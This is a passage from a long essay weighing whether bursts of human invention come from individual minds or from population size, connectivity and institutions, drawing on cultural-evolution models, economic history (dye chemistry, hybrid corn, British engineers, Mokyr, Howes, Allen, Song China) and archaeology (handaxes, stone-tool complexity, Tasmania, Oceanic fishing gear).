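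The formula also treats a and b as fixed, so a population above the threshold would improve at a steady rate forever. In practice, a craft usually gets harder to learn as it improves. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* cites a model by Alex Mesoudi in which rising learning costs produce a ceiling. It gives the example of mathematics, where students without a PhD have typically learned nothing developed after 1900. If a rises with skill, progress slows and eventually stops. Population size then determines how complex a culture can get, and a jump in population produces a burst of innovation that fades as the culture nears its new ceiling. This is a weaker claim than that bigger populations always innovate faster, but it would still explain accelerations at different times in different places.

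### Simultaneous discovery

If inventions arise when people combine ideas, people with access to the same ideas should often make the same invention, and they do. The writer Brian Potter, quoted in (Roughly) Daily, notes that Alexander Graham Bell reached the patent office with the telephone only hours before Elisha Gray. Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both patented integrated circuits in 1959, and Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle independently invented the jet engine in the 1930s.

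The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas collected 148 such cases in 1922. According to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and doesn't depend on any single inventor. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton went further, proposing that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). On this view, discoveries made only once need explaining. Merton's explanation, as Brooke describes it in the London Review of Books, was that somebody else would have made them if the first discoverer hadn't. His evidence included how much scientists worry about being beaten. The idea itself also had multiple discoverers, as Merton (1963) listed historians, lawyers, engineers, Marxists and anti-Marxists among those who had pointed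 out simultaneous discoveries over the previous century and a half.

The 148 cases prove that duplication happens, but not that it is the rule, because Ogburn and Thomas collected duplicates rather than sampling inventions at random. Merton's proposal is hard to test because, if a discovery with one discoverer counts as an interrupted duplicate, a record of a lone discoverer can't count against the proposal. Researchers would need independent evidence that rivals were close, such as unfinished drafts or abandoned patent applications.

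Even if duplication were universal, it wouldn't follow that inventors are ordinary. Muthukrishna and Henrich themselves point out that, in a population of millions, only Newton and Leibniz discovered calculus. Suppose one person in a million has the ability and background to make a certain discovery. A connected population of five million would contain about five such people, so losing any one of them would hardly matter. An isolated group of 5,000 would have about a 1 in 200 chance of containing even one. Simultaneous discovery is therefore good evidence that large societies can do without any particular inventor, but we would expect it whether inventors are rare or common. Baron-Cohen can accept it, since his 3 per cent of extreme systemizers would include many people who could take any one inventor's place.

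### The paradox of diversity

Recombination works best when people know different things, but those people also find it harder to understand each other and agree on what to do. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* models this trade-off as a choice about specialisation. Each person has a fixed capacity for learning, which they can devote to one field or divide among several. With ten fields, a specialist can learn one of them ten times as deeply as someone who studies them all, but has no knowledge in common with a specialist in another field.

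In the simulation, people form links with others who share a field, and coordination depends on how easily someone can cross the resulting network. When each person learns more fields, coordination improves but expertise falls. A larger population has more total expertise but is harder to coordinate, so the best balance between expertise and coordination depends on population size. A small town may have one doctor who treats everything, while a doctor in New York can specialise in one part of the kidney system only because other doctors cover the rest of the body.

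More contact can also reduce the variety of solutions that makes contact useful. *Group Coordination Catalyzes Individual and Cultural Intelligence* describes an experiment in which Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd asked groups to find the most effective combination of ingredients for a virtual remedy. Groups whose members were only partly connected maintained a wider range of solutions and were better at finding new combinations than fully connected groups. Reader, Morand-Ferron and Flynn (2016), in *Animal and human innovation*, explain that in a well-connected network, a mediocre solution spreads so easily that people stop exploring.

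Muthukrishna and Henrich accept that there can be too much connection, but think real societies are so much less connected than laboratory groups that they would probably still benefit from more. That may be right for a country, but it is hard to reconcile with the 2004 model. In that model, it is best for everyone to copy the same person, because the model assumes that results are equally spread out in every generation, however similar the learners' training was. If copying one master also makes people think alike, the spread, b, shrinks over time and the model exaggerates the benefit of a large N.

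### The inventor inside the model

This suggests the best reply in defense of the individual mind, that the formula already includes inventiveness. The spread b covers everything that makes learners turn out differently, including the experiments individuals carry out. Henrich attributes much of the improvement in technology to "lucky errors and occasional experiments".

If b were zero, every learner would fall short of the teacher by a, and skill would decline by that amount in each generation, even with a billion learners. With a single learner, the gain from choosing the best disappears, and skill declines whenever the average copy is worse than the original. Progress needs both variation and enough learners, and more of either increases the benefit of the other. At 1,000 learners, raising b by 10 per cent, with a unchanged, speeds up progress slightly more than doubling the number of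 learners does. Individual ability can also affect a, since quicker learners should lose less in copying.

Careless copying also raises b, so b is not a pure measure of inventiveness. A skilled experimenter also does more than widen the spread, since deliberate trials are presumably more likely to help than random slips. Both points make the model even less suited to deciding between minds and populations. Henrich assumes that all human groups have the same cognitive abilities, so in his model only numbers, contact and the difficulty of the craft can make one group progress faster than another. That assumption is sensible for comparing living peoples, but the model can't help settle whether *Homo sapiens* had more inventive minds than earlier humans, because it assumes the answer.

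Some supporters of the population view still give individuals a role. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* gives learning and creativity a key role, arguing that fairly weak intelligence, applied by many people over many generations, achieves more than any single genius. In *Beyond social learning*, Manvir Singh and colleagues complain that the emphasis on social learning has distracted researchers from the other mechanisms of cultural evolution. Perry and colleagues make a similar complaint about the neglect of invention.

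Muthukrishna and Henrich agree that individual differences matter, but they see those differences as partly a product of the collective brain. When Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, each additional year added an estimated 3.7 points to IQ. They also note that IQ correlates at only 0.20 with measures of creativity, so even a large rise in test scores might do little for invention. Still, the schooling result shows that a society can change its members' mental abilities without changing their genes. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What makes us smart*, extend this to political, legal and scientific institutions, which they think can turn "mindless mobs into wise crowds" by encouraging some ways of thinking and suppressing others. If so, a population could become more inventive without growing, by changing the rules under which its members share and test ideas.

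## The case that invention became a deliberate method in modern times

The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead argued in *The Nineteenth Century* (1925) that Europeans made invention a deliberate method in that century. He thought writing was a greater invention than the steam engine, but people took roughly a thousand years to develop writing and only about a hundred to develop the steam engine. When writing came into general use, nobody was waiting for the next advance. In the nineteenth century, he wrote, change became "quick, conscious, and expected".

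Whitehead compared science to a mine rather than a storehouse, because a scientific idea is not yet an invention that someone can pick up and use. Somebody has to design the product, and part of the new method was learning how to get from the idea to the product through a "disciplined attack upon one difficulty after another". He thought the English middle class had been the first to exploit modern technology, but that the Germans had worked out how to exploit it deliberately. Their technical schools and universities trained researchers, so progress no longer depended on a genius or a lucky thought.

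Whitehead's claim combines the expectation that things can be improved with a procedure for improving them. A society could have either without the other. He also saw a limit to the procedure. He called the last twenty years of the nineteenth century "efficient, dull, and half-hearted" because professionals made rapid progress in every science, but mostly within its accepted ideas. Albert Einstein, who did as much as anyone to overturn those ideas in physics, was a patent examiner in 1905.

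### The dye chemists and Menlo Park

The German dye industry is the best early example of invention as a deliberate method. William Perkin, an English chemistry student, accidentally made the first commercially successful synthetic dye in London in 1856 while trying to make quinine. Britain had the coal tar needed to make the new dyes and the largest textile industry to buy them. But German firms hired many university-trained chemists, and by 1914 they made most of the world's synthetic dyes.

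Indigo was their hardest problem. Adolf Baeyer synthesised it in 1880, but his method cost far too much to compete with indigo from plants. Chemists at the German firm BASF spent the next 17 years looking for a cheaper route, and the company put about 18 million marks into the project before it began selling synthetic indigo in 1897. By 1900 it employed about 150 chemists. Even this systematic search needed some luck. One step of the process was too slow until a thermometer broke in the mixture and the spilled mercury sped up the reaction. BASF could benefit from the accident because it had paid for years of trials in which one could happen, and for chemists who could understand the result.

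Thomas Edison opened his laboratory at Menlo Park, New Jersey, in 1876, and reportedly promised a minor invention every ten days and a big one every six months or so. He started with a handful of assistants and had several dozen by 1880, including machinists, glassblowers and a mathematician, Francis Upton. The laboratory produced the phonograph in 1877 and a practical electric lamp in 1879. Edison obtained about 400 patents for work he did there over some six years, or one every five or six days. Patents vary in importance, so this doesn't prove that he kept his promise, but no lone inventor could have run so many projects at once. Baron-Cohen counts Edison among his extreme systemizers, but at Menlo Park Edison's talent is hard to separate from that of the people he paid to carry out the trials.

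Large American companies soon copied the Germans. According to a BBVA OpenMind essay on American innovation, General Electric, Alcoa and others had set up laboratories by the first decade of the twentieth century, as chemistry and electrical engineering came to require more than the tinkering behind most earlier American technology. General Electric and the telephone company AT&T were also acting defensively, because their key patents were expiring and they expected more competition.

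These laboratories also watched for inventions elsewhere and advised managers on which to buy. Many of the chemical company Du Pont's major innovations in this period came from outside. A company's list of new products is therefore a poor measure of what its researchers invented. Because its staff had the job of finding and finishing other people's ideas, the laboratory also looks more like a well-connected part of the collective brain than a replacement for it.

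### Hybrid corn, a method of inventing

The economist Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, studied a method of invention on a scale small enough to measure. He described hybrid corn, which American farmers took up in the 1930s and 1940s, as "an invention of a method of inventing" rather than a single new product.

In an ordinary cornfield the wind carries pollen from plant to plant, so breeders have little control over the parents of each kernel. To make a hybrid, they first pollinate each plant with its own pollen for four or more years, discarding the poor plants. This produces inbred lines, which are uniform but weak. When breeders cross two unrelated inbred lines, the vigour returns, and some crosses do much better than the original varieties. Nobody can predict which crosses will do so, so breeders make many and test them.

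George Shull suggested this procedure in 1908, and Edward East reached similar conclusions independently. Neither could make it profitable, because the hybrid seed grew on weak inbred plants, which produced few kernels, often the wrong size for planting machines. In 1918 Donald Jones, at the Connecticut Agricultural Experiment Station, proposed the double cross. A breeder crosses line A with line B and line C with line D, then crosses the two results. The seed for sale then grows on a vigorous plant, which produces plenty of it.

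No corn, including Jones's, grows well everywhere. Each hybrid suits a particular length of growing season, which depends mostly on latitude, and the American Southeast also had insects and diseases that the Midwest did not. Breeders had to repeat the work for each region, so hybrids spread faster from east to west than from north to south, and good ones for the South appeared only in the mid-1940s.

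Griliches summarised each state's switch to hybrids with an S-shaped curve, the logistic:

P = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here P is the percentage of corn land planted with hybrids in year t, and K is the ceiling at which that percentage levels off. The number a sets the curve's position in time, and b sets how fast it rises. A state takes about 4/b years to get from 12 to 88 per cent of its ceiling. The table converts his estimates into years.

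| State | Reached 10% of its ceiling | Years from 12% to 88% of its ceiling | Ceiling (% of corn land) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 3.9 | 100 |
| Wisconsin | 1936 | 5.8 | 91 |
| Kentucky | 1940 | 6.8 | 90 |
| Texas | 1944 | 7.2 | 78 |
| Louisiana | 1945 | 8.9 | 53 |
| Georgia | 1948 | 8.0 | 80 |

Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, attributed most of the pattern to profit rather than to southern farmers being set in their ways. Seed companies first entered the areas where farmers grew the most corn for the size of the district. Once seed was available, farmers switched faster where they had more to gain. Hybrids yielded about 15 to 20 per cent more almost everywhere, which meant an extra 9 to 12 bushels an acre on land that had given 60, but only 3 or 4 on land that had given 20. Even in Iowa, hardly any farmers planted their whole crop with hybrids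 the first time.

Profit is a better explanation of where people applied the method than of where they invented it. Jones worked in Connecticut, far from the main market for corn seed, at a public research station that didn't depend on selling any. From 1925, the Department of Agriculture and the Corn Belt stations ran a joint breeding programme, freely exchanging information and breeding material. The method therefore depended on public research as well as private companies. Griliches measured how farmers adopted the results, not how quickly earlier breeders had improved ordinary corn, so his data can't show how much the method sped up breeding.

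Methods of invention also differ in how widely they apply. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2018) contrast optical lenses with the Oncomouse, a mouse that scientists engineered for research. Lenses made spectacles possible and also led to the microscope and telescope, which opened up whole fields of study. The Oncomouse changed medical research but is no help in designing aircraft. They think AI may turn out to be a very general method. The double cross worked for other crops as well as corn, but it was still a method for breeders. Whitehead had in mind a general ability to come up with such methods, which one successful case can't establish.

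### Engineers before laboratories

Historians usually date the Industrial Revolution from about the 1760s to the 1830s, decades before Menlo Park or the dye laboratories. If a new method of invention helped cause it, the method must have existed in an earlier form. Hanlon (2022) set out to test Whitehead's claim in *The Rise of the Engineer* and concluded that this earlier form was the engineering profession.

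Engineers held almost no British patents before 1760, but they held about 10 per cent in the first decade of the nineteenth century, 20 per cent by the 1840s and just under 30 per cent by the 1860s. They also produced more patents each than any other kind of inventor, worked more often with partners and invented across a wider range of technologies. To check whether "engineer" was just a new name for people who had always invented, Hanlon followed individual inventors over their careers. He found that they patented and collaborated more once they began calling themselves engineers. In French patents from 1791 to 1843, engineers were again unusually productive, but their numbers didn't grow as they did in Britain, and many of them were British.

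This is much better evidence than a few famous names, and it puts the change a century earlier than the German universities that Whitehead admired. It doesn't establish whether the profession or the growth came first. Hanlon quotes the historian of engineering A. W. Skempton, who thought there were too few large projects before 1760 to keep trained engineers employed. If so, a growing economy may have created the profession, which then helped the economy grow further. Some inventors might also have started calling themselves engineers only after a first success, in which case their later patents would partly reflect talent or reputation. And in the 1860s more than 70 per cent of patents still belonged to people who weren't engineers.

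In Hanlon's theory, engineers specialized in inventing. Adam Smith had argued that workers produce more when each concentrates on one task. Hanlon applies this idea to design and builds it into one of Romer's growth models. He presents specialization as one cause among several, and his theory doesn't explain what the specialists knew that earlier inventors didn't.

### Knowing how and knowing why

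The economic historian Joel Mokyr received half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for his answer to that question. He divides useful knowledge into two kinds. Prescriptive knowledge tells people how to do something, like a recipe or a set of drawings. Propositional knowledge describes regularities in nature and so explains why the recipe works. *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), the Nobel committee's summary for general readers, says that inventors before the Industrial Revolution mostly had prescriptive knowledge without the propositional kind.

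Someone who has a recipe but doesn't know why it works will find the recipe hard to improve. If it fails with a new material, they can only find out which step to change by trying them all. They also can't tell which goals are hopeless, and people spent years trying to make gold or build perpetual motion machines.

In Mokyr's account, the two kinds of knowledge began to contribute to each other during the Enlightenment. Knowledge of air pressure and vacuums helped engineers improve the steam engine, and knowing how oxygen removes carbon from molten iron helped steelmakers. Practice also raised questions for science, and Sadi Carnot's 1824 study of steam engines became one of the foundations of thermodynamics. Advances in each kind of knowledge made advances in the other more likely, so invention didn't stop after a few successes.

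Mokyr most wants to explain that persistence. Hanlon quotes his remark that the real miracle of the Industrial Revolution was that it "did not peter out". According to the committee's summary, incomes in Britain and Sweden showed hardly any lasting growth between 1300 and 1700, despite the printing press and other important inventions. Over the past 200 years, income per person in both countries has grown by about 1.5 per cent a year, enough to multiply it nearly twentyfold.

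Besides knowledge, the explanation includes Britain's artisans and engineers, who could turn a design into a working machine, and a society that tolerated change. New technology threatens people who benefit from the old, and they try to stop it. The committee credits the British Parliament with giving such groups a place to bargain rather than simply block change. In *The Intellectual Origins of Modern Economic Growth*, Mokyr (2005) traces the attitude behind all this to the programme of Francis Bacon, the seventeenth-century philosopher who wanted natural philosophy to solve practical problems.

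Until recently, nobody had directly tested the feedback between theoretical and applied knowledge. Koschnick (2025), in *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?*, used texts from England between 1600 and 1800 to estimate how much each helped the other. The feedback became positive in the second half of the eighteenth century and was associated with more patenting. Mokyr's theory predicts this timing, and the result could easily have contradicted it. The study can't explain why England was first, because that would require the same measurements for countries where growth didn't take off.

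By 1914 almost every rich industrial country had been exposed to the Enlightenment, but Mokyr himself writes that such correlations "do not constitute proof" without a mechanism linking ideas to growth. *A Nobel for the Economics of Technology* (2025), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, welcomed the award but objected to the committee's claim that the winners had "explained" innovation-driven growth, on the grounds that nobody has yet fully explained it.

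### The improving mentality

Some inventions of the period needed no science. In 1733 John Kay invented the flying shuttle, which let a weaver send the thread across the loom much faster. The historian Anton Howes points out in *Is Innovation in Human Nature?* that Kay added only some wood and string, and that people had been weaving for about 5,000 years. Any of millions of skilled weavers could have done the same, and Howes concludes that it had never occurred to them to try. In his view, innovation isn't part of human nature, and people innovate because they have picked up the idea of innovating from someone else.

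Howes calls this idea the improving mentality, which matches the attitude in Whitehead's claim rather than the procedure. For *How Innovation Accelerated in Britain 1651-1851* (Capitalism's Cradle), he collected what he could find about the lives of 677 British innovators, including their teachers, employers, friends and neighbours. Nearly all of them began to innovate after meeting other inventors, who often did not pass on a technique. Joseph Bramah, a young cabinet-maker, watched his employers improve toilets and went on to invent locks and hydraulic presses. The architect Robert Salmon got a hernia and designed a truss to treat it. Howes later told Economics Detective (2017) that he had extended the list to more than 1,000 people, going back to 1551, and that many had worked outside their own trades.

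More than 80 per cent of the 677 also tried to spread innovation, by publishing, lecturing, funding others or founding societies. About 40 per cent held patents, and they rarely sued anyone for copying them. Howes compares this mentality to a religion whose believers preach. He thinks earlier outbreaks of innovation died down because they lacked such preachers. Most of his innovators never took out a patent, so the patent data in the studies by Hanlon and Koschnick leave out their work.

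The design has a serious gap, however, because Howes studied only people who became innovators and can't say how many of their contemporaries also knew inventors but never invented anything. A successful inventor in London would have known many other inventors even if meeting them had no effect. People who published and lectured were also more likely to leave records, which could inflate the 80 per cent. A better test would compare the apprentices of inventive masters with similar apprentices in ordinary workshops. Howes himself acknowledges that he can't explain why Britain was unique by looking at Britain alone.

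If he is right, the theory is a problem for both accounts that place the capacity earlier. Baron-Cohen thinks people have experimented continuously for at least 70,000 years, which is hard to reconcile with weavers not improving the shuttle for 5,000 years. Muthukrishna and Henrich would expect such a simple improvement to arise by luck or copying error in so large a population. They could fairly reply that one overlooked invention is weak evidence about thousands of others, and that people learned the improving mentality itself from each other.

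The mentality also makes the starting date harder to determine. Howes told the Works in Progress podcast that by 1700 Britain was already the place everyone looked to for innovation. This was before Hanlon's engineers appeared and before Koschnick's feedback turned positive, so neither could have given Britain its early lead, though both could help explain why innovation sped up afterwards.

### High wages, cheap coal and skilled hands

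The economic historian Robert Allen thinks that people invented these machines in Britain because they were profitable there. British wages were high compared with the cost of equipment, and coal was very cheap near the mines. Allen calculated that a spinning jenny, an early machine for spinning cotton, would have returned about 38 per cent a year in Britain, 2.5 per cent in France and a negative amount in India. Even if French inventors were just as clever and as fond of improvement, they had no reason to spend years developing a machine that few people would buy.

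The steam engine fits this account even better. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 burned so much fuel that it made little sense to use it anywhere except at a coal mine. Its use in British mines gave British engineers the chance to improve it, and they gradually reduced its coal consumption until it was profitable even where fuel was expensive. Allen can therefore explain both why the engine developed in Britain and why other countries adopted it later. His argument is close to Griliches's finding for corn, that where a new technique catches on depends on its profitability.

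The explanation from wages and coal is less convincing for invention in general. The innovators Howes studied improved gardening, surgery and chimney-sweeping, where neither coal nor expensive labour mattered much. High wages also cannot explain why German firms took over synthetic dyes from Britain, where wages were higher.

*The Last Crusade*, a post on an online forum about economic progress, discusses a study of English counties which found that by 1831 the textile industry had grown most where wages were low and mechanical skills were common. Wages, skills and access to markets together accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in textile employment. This contradicts a simple version of Allen's theory, in which machines appear wherever workers cost most. But Allen was comparing countries, and a low-wage English county could still have paid more than France or India. A manufacturer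 who wanted to save labour might also have built the mill where labour was cheapest. The study is therefore stronger evidence for the importance of skill than against the importance of high wages.

Historians who credit craft skill have a strong case for the early inventions. Newcomen was an ironmonger. James Hargreaves, who invented the jenny, was a weaver, and Richard Arkwright, who made a fortune from a rival spinning machine, had been a barber and wig-maker. They needed craftsmen who could cut gears accurately and keep a machine running, because even a great invention is worth little until such people have made it reliable. Meisenzahl and Mokyr (2011) themselves stress this skill in *The Rate and Direction of Invention in the British Industrial Revolution*. They studied 759 mechanics and engineers and argue that Britain's advantage lay in the many craftsmen who could adapt and "tweak"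 other people's inventions.

Mokyr can accept that both science and craft mattered, and the evidence suggests that their importance changed over time. Skilled trial and error can account for most eighteenth-century textile machinery, but not for synthetic indigo, because no dyer could have found the route from coal tar without chemistry. Even if the craft historians are right about how the Industrial Revolution began, Mokyr and Whitehead can still be right about why it continued after the easier mechanical improvements had been made.

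### Song China

Britain was not the first society to have a burst of invention. Howes mentions the Renaissance, the Dutch Golden Age and China under the Song dynasty (960–1279). In Song China, Bi Sheng made movable type in the 1040s, about 400 years before Gutenberg. Sailors began to steer by magnetic compass, armies used gunpowder weapons, and the government issued paper money. Northern ironmakers burned coal as forests ran short, and the historian Robert Hartwell estimated that China produced about 125,000 tons of iron in 1078, several times as much as England did in 1700. Other historians dispute the figure, but not that the industry was very large.

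The Song had no patents, research universities or industrial laboratories, so a society can invent rapidly without them. Its government did take an active interest. In 1012 the emperor Zhenzong had a fast-ripening rice from Champa, in what is now Vietnam, distributed to farmers in the lower Yangzi region. But the burst of invention did not last, which is the best evidence that a society needs something more to keep inventing at that rate.

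Population size alone can't explain why the industrial revolution happened in Britain and not in China. China had about 100 million people around 1100, and its population had at least tripled by 1800, when Great Britain had fewer than 11 million. Muthukrishna and Henrich could answer that European inventors and scholars were better connected, since they could draw on each other's work across the continent. That may be true, but they would have to measure those contacts in both Europe and China to show it.

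Cheap coal wasn't enough by itself either, since the Song ironmakers had plenty of it, and Allen's theory also needs high wages. In *The Market for Ideas and the Origins of Economic Growth*, Mokyr argues that politics was an important difference, because Europe's division into many states made it hard for the authorities to suppress innovators. A thinker in trouble with one ruler could move to another's territory, whereas an empire could enforce its views more widely. Deutsch's theory that most societies suppressed creativity would lead us to expect the same. But the Song burst itself took place in a large, centralised state, so political unity can't have prevented invention. At most, unity made it easier for a later government to stop it.

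War complicates all these comparisons. In 1127 the Jurchen, a people from the northeast, captured the Song capital, Kaifeng, and drove the dynasty south. In the 1090s the official Su Song had completed a clock tower in the city, about 12 metres high, with a water wheel that turned astronomical instruments. The Jurchen took it apart and carried it away. Su Song had left a detailed description with drawings of the parts, but when the southern government tried to build another, nobody could make it work.

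## Did minds change or did populations? Archaeology and animal comparisons

Patents and research laboratories came too late to explain cultural change in prehistory, so for most of that period the competing explanations are changes in minds and changes in populations. A change in the brain should have set off one burst of invention, while changes in population or contact between groups should have produced several, with some reversals.

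### The tool that hardly changed

A handaxe is a stone flaked on both sides, usually into a teardrop or oval shape. People made handaxes from about 1.7 million years ago until 300,000 to 200,000 years ago, in Africa, Europe and much of Asia. The later ones tend to be thinner and more regular, but after more than 50,000 generations they are recognisably the same tool. By comparison, people invented writing about 200 generations ago.

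Researchers disagree about why the handaxe changed so little. *The acheulean handaxe* suggests that genes partly guided the makers, as they guide the songs of many birds. *Costs of Early Stone Toolmaking cannot Establish the Presence of Know-how Copying* argues that individuals could work out the technique for themselves, so each generation may have reinvented much the same tool. Others think populations were too small to retain improvements. If genes or repeated reinvention produced the handaxe, its makers had little cumulative culture to speed up, but if the problem was small populations, they may have been capable inventors whose ideas were lost when they died.

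Late handaxe makers also used more varied techniques than their handaxes suggest. At Jaljulia in Israel, they struck flakes in several ways and reworked some handaxes to produce carefully planned flakes. *Late Acheulian stone-working by the riverbank* treats these reworked handaxes as early evidence of cumulative culture. It also warns that some apparent differences between sites may exist only because research teams use different terms for the same thing.

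### A late mutation or a long build-up

The archaeologist Richard Klein made the best-known case for a sudden change. He proposed that a genetic mutation about 50,000 years ago altered the brain, perhaps by making fully modern language possible. People had looked much like us for tens of thousands of years by then, but he argued that art, jewellery and carefully shaped bone tools became common only after that date. On the South African coast, earlier people rarely fished, and they hunted placid eland more often than dangerous buffalo. About 100,000 years ago, people with modern skeletons in what is now Israel used much the same stone tools as Neanderthals. Klein concluded that the modern mind appeared long after the modern body.

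In *The Revolution That Wasn't* (2000), Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks replied that Africans had been developing these behaviours for more than 200,000 years. They took the usual list of modern behaviours and dated each item in the African record. Blades, grindstones and prepared pigment appeared by about 280,000 years ago, shellfish gathering and long-distance exchange by about 140,000, and bone tools and mining by about 100,000. They argued that the change looked sudden in Europe because *Homo sapiens* arrived there with habits already developed in Africa, and that archaeologists had treated Europe as the standard.

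Later work has mostly supported them. Shipton, Roberts and colleagues (2018), in *78,000-year-old record of Middle and Later Stone Age innovation*, described Panga ya Saidi, a cave near the Kenyan coast. Toolkits there changed about 67,000 years ago, but new techniques and ornaments then appeared at different times, with no steady progression or single revolution. Eleanor Scerri and Manuel Will took the same view of Africa as a whole in *The Revolution That Still Isn't* (2023).

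Klein could answer that the early finds are rare. A few beads show that somebody could make beads, while a change in the mind would explain why almost everybody began to. This is a fair distinction, but *The acheulean handaxe* identifies a harder problem. A mental change about 100,000 years ago could explain why signs of modern behaviour appear at several African sites between 90,000 and 70,000 years ago, but not why they disappear between 75,000 and 60,000 years ago and return later, at different times in different places. A change 50,000 years ago might explain the return but not the first appearance.

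People presumably didn't lose a gene and then get it back, so something else must have changed. Obvious candidates are the number of people, the contact between them, and the climate, which could have forced people to abandon one way of life and take up another.

### Counting the steps in a stone tool

Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity*, looked for an earlier turning point, when stone tools became too complicated for one inexperienced person to invent. They measured complexity by counting procedural units, the distinct kinds of step in making a tool, such as preparing an edge before striking it. Making a flake from Ethiopia, about 2.6 million years old, took three.

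They also needed to know how complicated a tool could get without cumulative culture. ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) describes their three baselines, which were the tools of chimpanzees and other primates, stone tools from experiments with inexperienced people, and random flaking. These took between one and six steps. The ancient tools became longer to make as follows:

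| Period | Steps |
|---|---|
| 3.3 million to 1.8 million years ago | 2 to 4 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4 to 7 |
| After 600,000 years ago | 5 to 18 |

Tools from the middle period only slightly exceeded the baselines. The clear rise began about 600,000 years ago, twice the age of *Homo sapiens*, so Neanderthals and modern humans may both have inherited cumulative culture from a common ancestor. In *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions*, Paige (2022) had already found no qualitative difference in complexity between Neanderthal and modern human stone tools.

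In that earlier work, his doctoral thesis, Paige compared 1,197 collections of tools with primate tools and random flaking, and estimated that cumulative culture began about two million years ago. His two estimates differ by 1.4 million years, which shows how much the answer depends on the baseline and the sample. Even the later date is far too early for Klein or Baron-Cohen to explain the start of cumulative culture, though they could still claim to explain a later acceleration.

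An early date doesn't favour populations over minds, because brains were also getting much bigger during this period. *Expanding the causal menu* adds climate as another possible cause. From about 800,000 years ago the climate swung more sharply between warm and cold, which probably made food less reliable. People who risked going hungry had more reason to make better tools.

### What the ground preserves

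Sampling may explain part of the jump in the step counts. According to ScienceAlert's *A critical boom in technology*, Paige and Perreault covered 3.3 million years with 62 tool-making sequences from 57 sites. The more tools archaeologists have from a period, the more likely they are to have found an unusually complicated one, and Paige warned in his thesis that sites from the past million years are over-represented. He also thought that uncertain dates and errors in measuring technology could affect any estimate of when progress sped up.

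Counting the steps needed to make stone tools also leaves out work done in materials that rot. At Kalambo Falls in Zambia, waterlogged ground preserved two logs that somebody had cut to fit together about 476,000 years ago. In most places the logs would have rotted, leaving only the stone tools. A tool with a handle needs wood and often a binding or glue, each of which has to be prepared in its own way. Technology could therefore have become more complicated for a very long time without leaving evidence in the stone tools.

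Excavation has been uneven too. Much of what archaeologists know about the African Middle Stone Age comes from the south of the continent, so an absence elsewhere may mean only that nobody has dug in the right place. New finds can also change dates substantially. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* dates the oldest known site with Oldowan tools, Nyayanga in Kenya, to about 2.9 million years ago, while the earliest such sites in Ethiopia are no more than 2.75 million years old. Further digging tends to make beginnings look earlier and more gradual, which weakens arguments that rely on a sudden beginning.

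### What Tasmania lost

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. The archaeologist Rhys Jones argued that the islanders' technology then became simpler, and Henrich built his copying model to explain why. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had a much smaller toolkit than people on the mainland. This comparison alone can't establish a loss, because mainlanders may have invented some of their tools after the sea rose.

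Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, argued that the only kind of artefact the Tasmanians are known to have given up is the bone point, which they stopped making about 4,000 years ago. Bone points were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians continued to make woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which were all harder to make, whereas in Henrich's model the hardest skills should disappear first.

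Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, replied that a bone point has to be judged together with all the techniques it was used in. If people needed bone points to sew fitted clothes, for example, they might have lost something much more complicated than a sharpened bone. But someone would still have to show that Tasmanians once had such clothes, and Henrich and colleagues left the details for a separate paper. They added that little in the theory depends on Tasmania.

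They are right about that, although Tasmania made the theory famous. At least 6,000 years passed between the flooding and the loss of bone points, so the loss could have had other causes. The Polar Inuit are a much better example of the same process because their losses came soon after the epidemic.

Easy techniques seem to persist. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, examined the dates of African Oldowan sites and found no gap long enough to suggest that people had forgotten how to make stone tools. This is consistent with Henrich's model, because a few people can maintain a simple craft. It is also consistent with the theory that individuals reinvented these tools, since a technique that anyone can rediscover quickly would leave no long gap.

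### Fishing gear in Oceania

Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested the population view on islands in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010). Earlier tests had used groups on continents, where nobody knew how much contact there was between neighbours. Islands are easier to separate, so Kline and Boyd compared the fishing tools that ten island societies used around the time of early European contact, and recorded whether each had much contact with others.

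| Society | Population | Contact | Kinds of tool | Average parts per tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malekula | 1,100 | Low | 13 | 3.2 |
| Tikopia | 1,500 | Low | 22 | 4.7 |
| Santa Cruz | 3,600 | Low | 24 | 4.0 |
| Yap | 4,791 | High | 43 | 5.0 |
| Lau Islands, Fiji | 7,400 | High | 33 | 5.0 |
| Trobriand Islands | 8,000 | High | 19 | 4.0 |
| Chuuk | 9,200 | High | 40 | 3.8 |
| Manus | 13,000 | Low | 28 | 6.6 |
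| Tonga | 17,500 | High | 55 | 5.4 |
| Hawaii | 275,000 | Low | 71 | 6.6 |

In these figures, doubling the population goes with about 20 per cent more kinds of tool. Leaving out Hawaii, which had by far the largest population, raises the figure to about 27 per cent, so Hawaii alone doesn't explain the pattern. Contact seems to matter too. Yap had only a third more people than Santa Cruz, but it traded widely and had nearly twice as many kinds of tool. The Trobriand Islands are an exception, since they had plenty of contact and a mid-sized population but fewer kinds of tool than Tikopia.

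This is the best field evidence for the population view, but ten societies are a small sample. Vaesen and colleagues also point out that larger societies tend to have more specialists. A full-time canoe builder gets more practice and can learn harder techniques, so a big population might have better tools even if having more people to copy made no difference. Henrich and colleagues reply that specialisation is part of the same process, because people start to specialise when there is too much for one person to learn. That is plausible, but it means we can't tell from the data how much of the effect comes from copying.

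### Which population counts?

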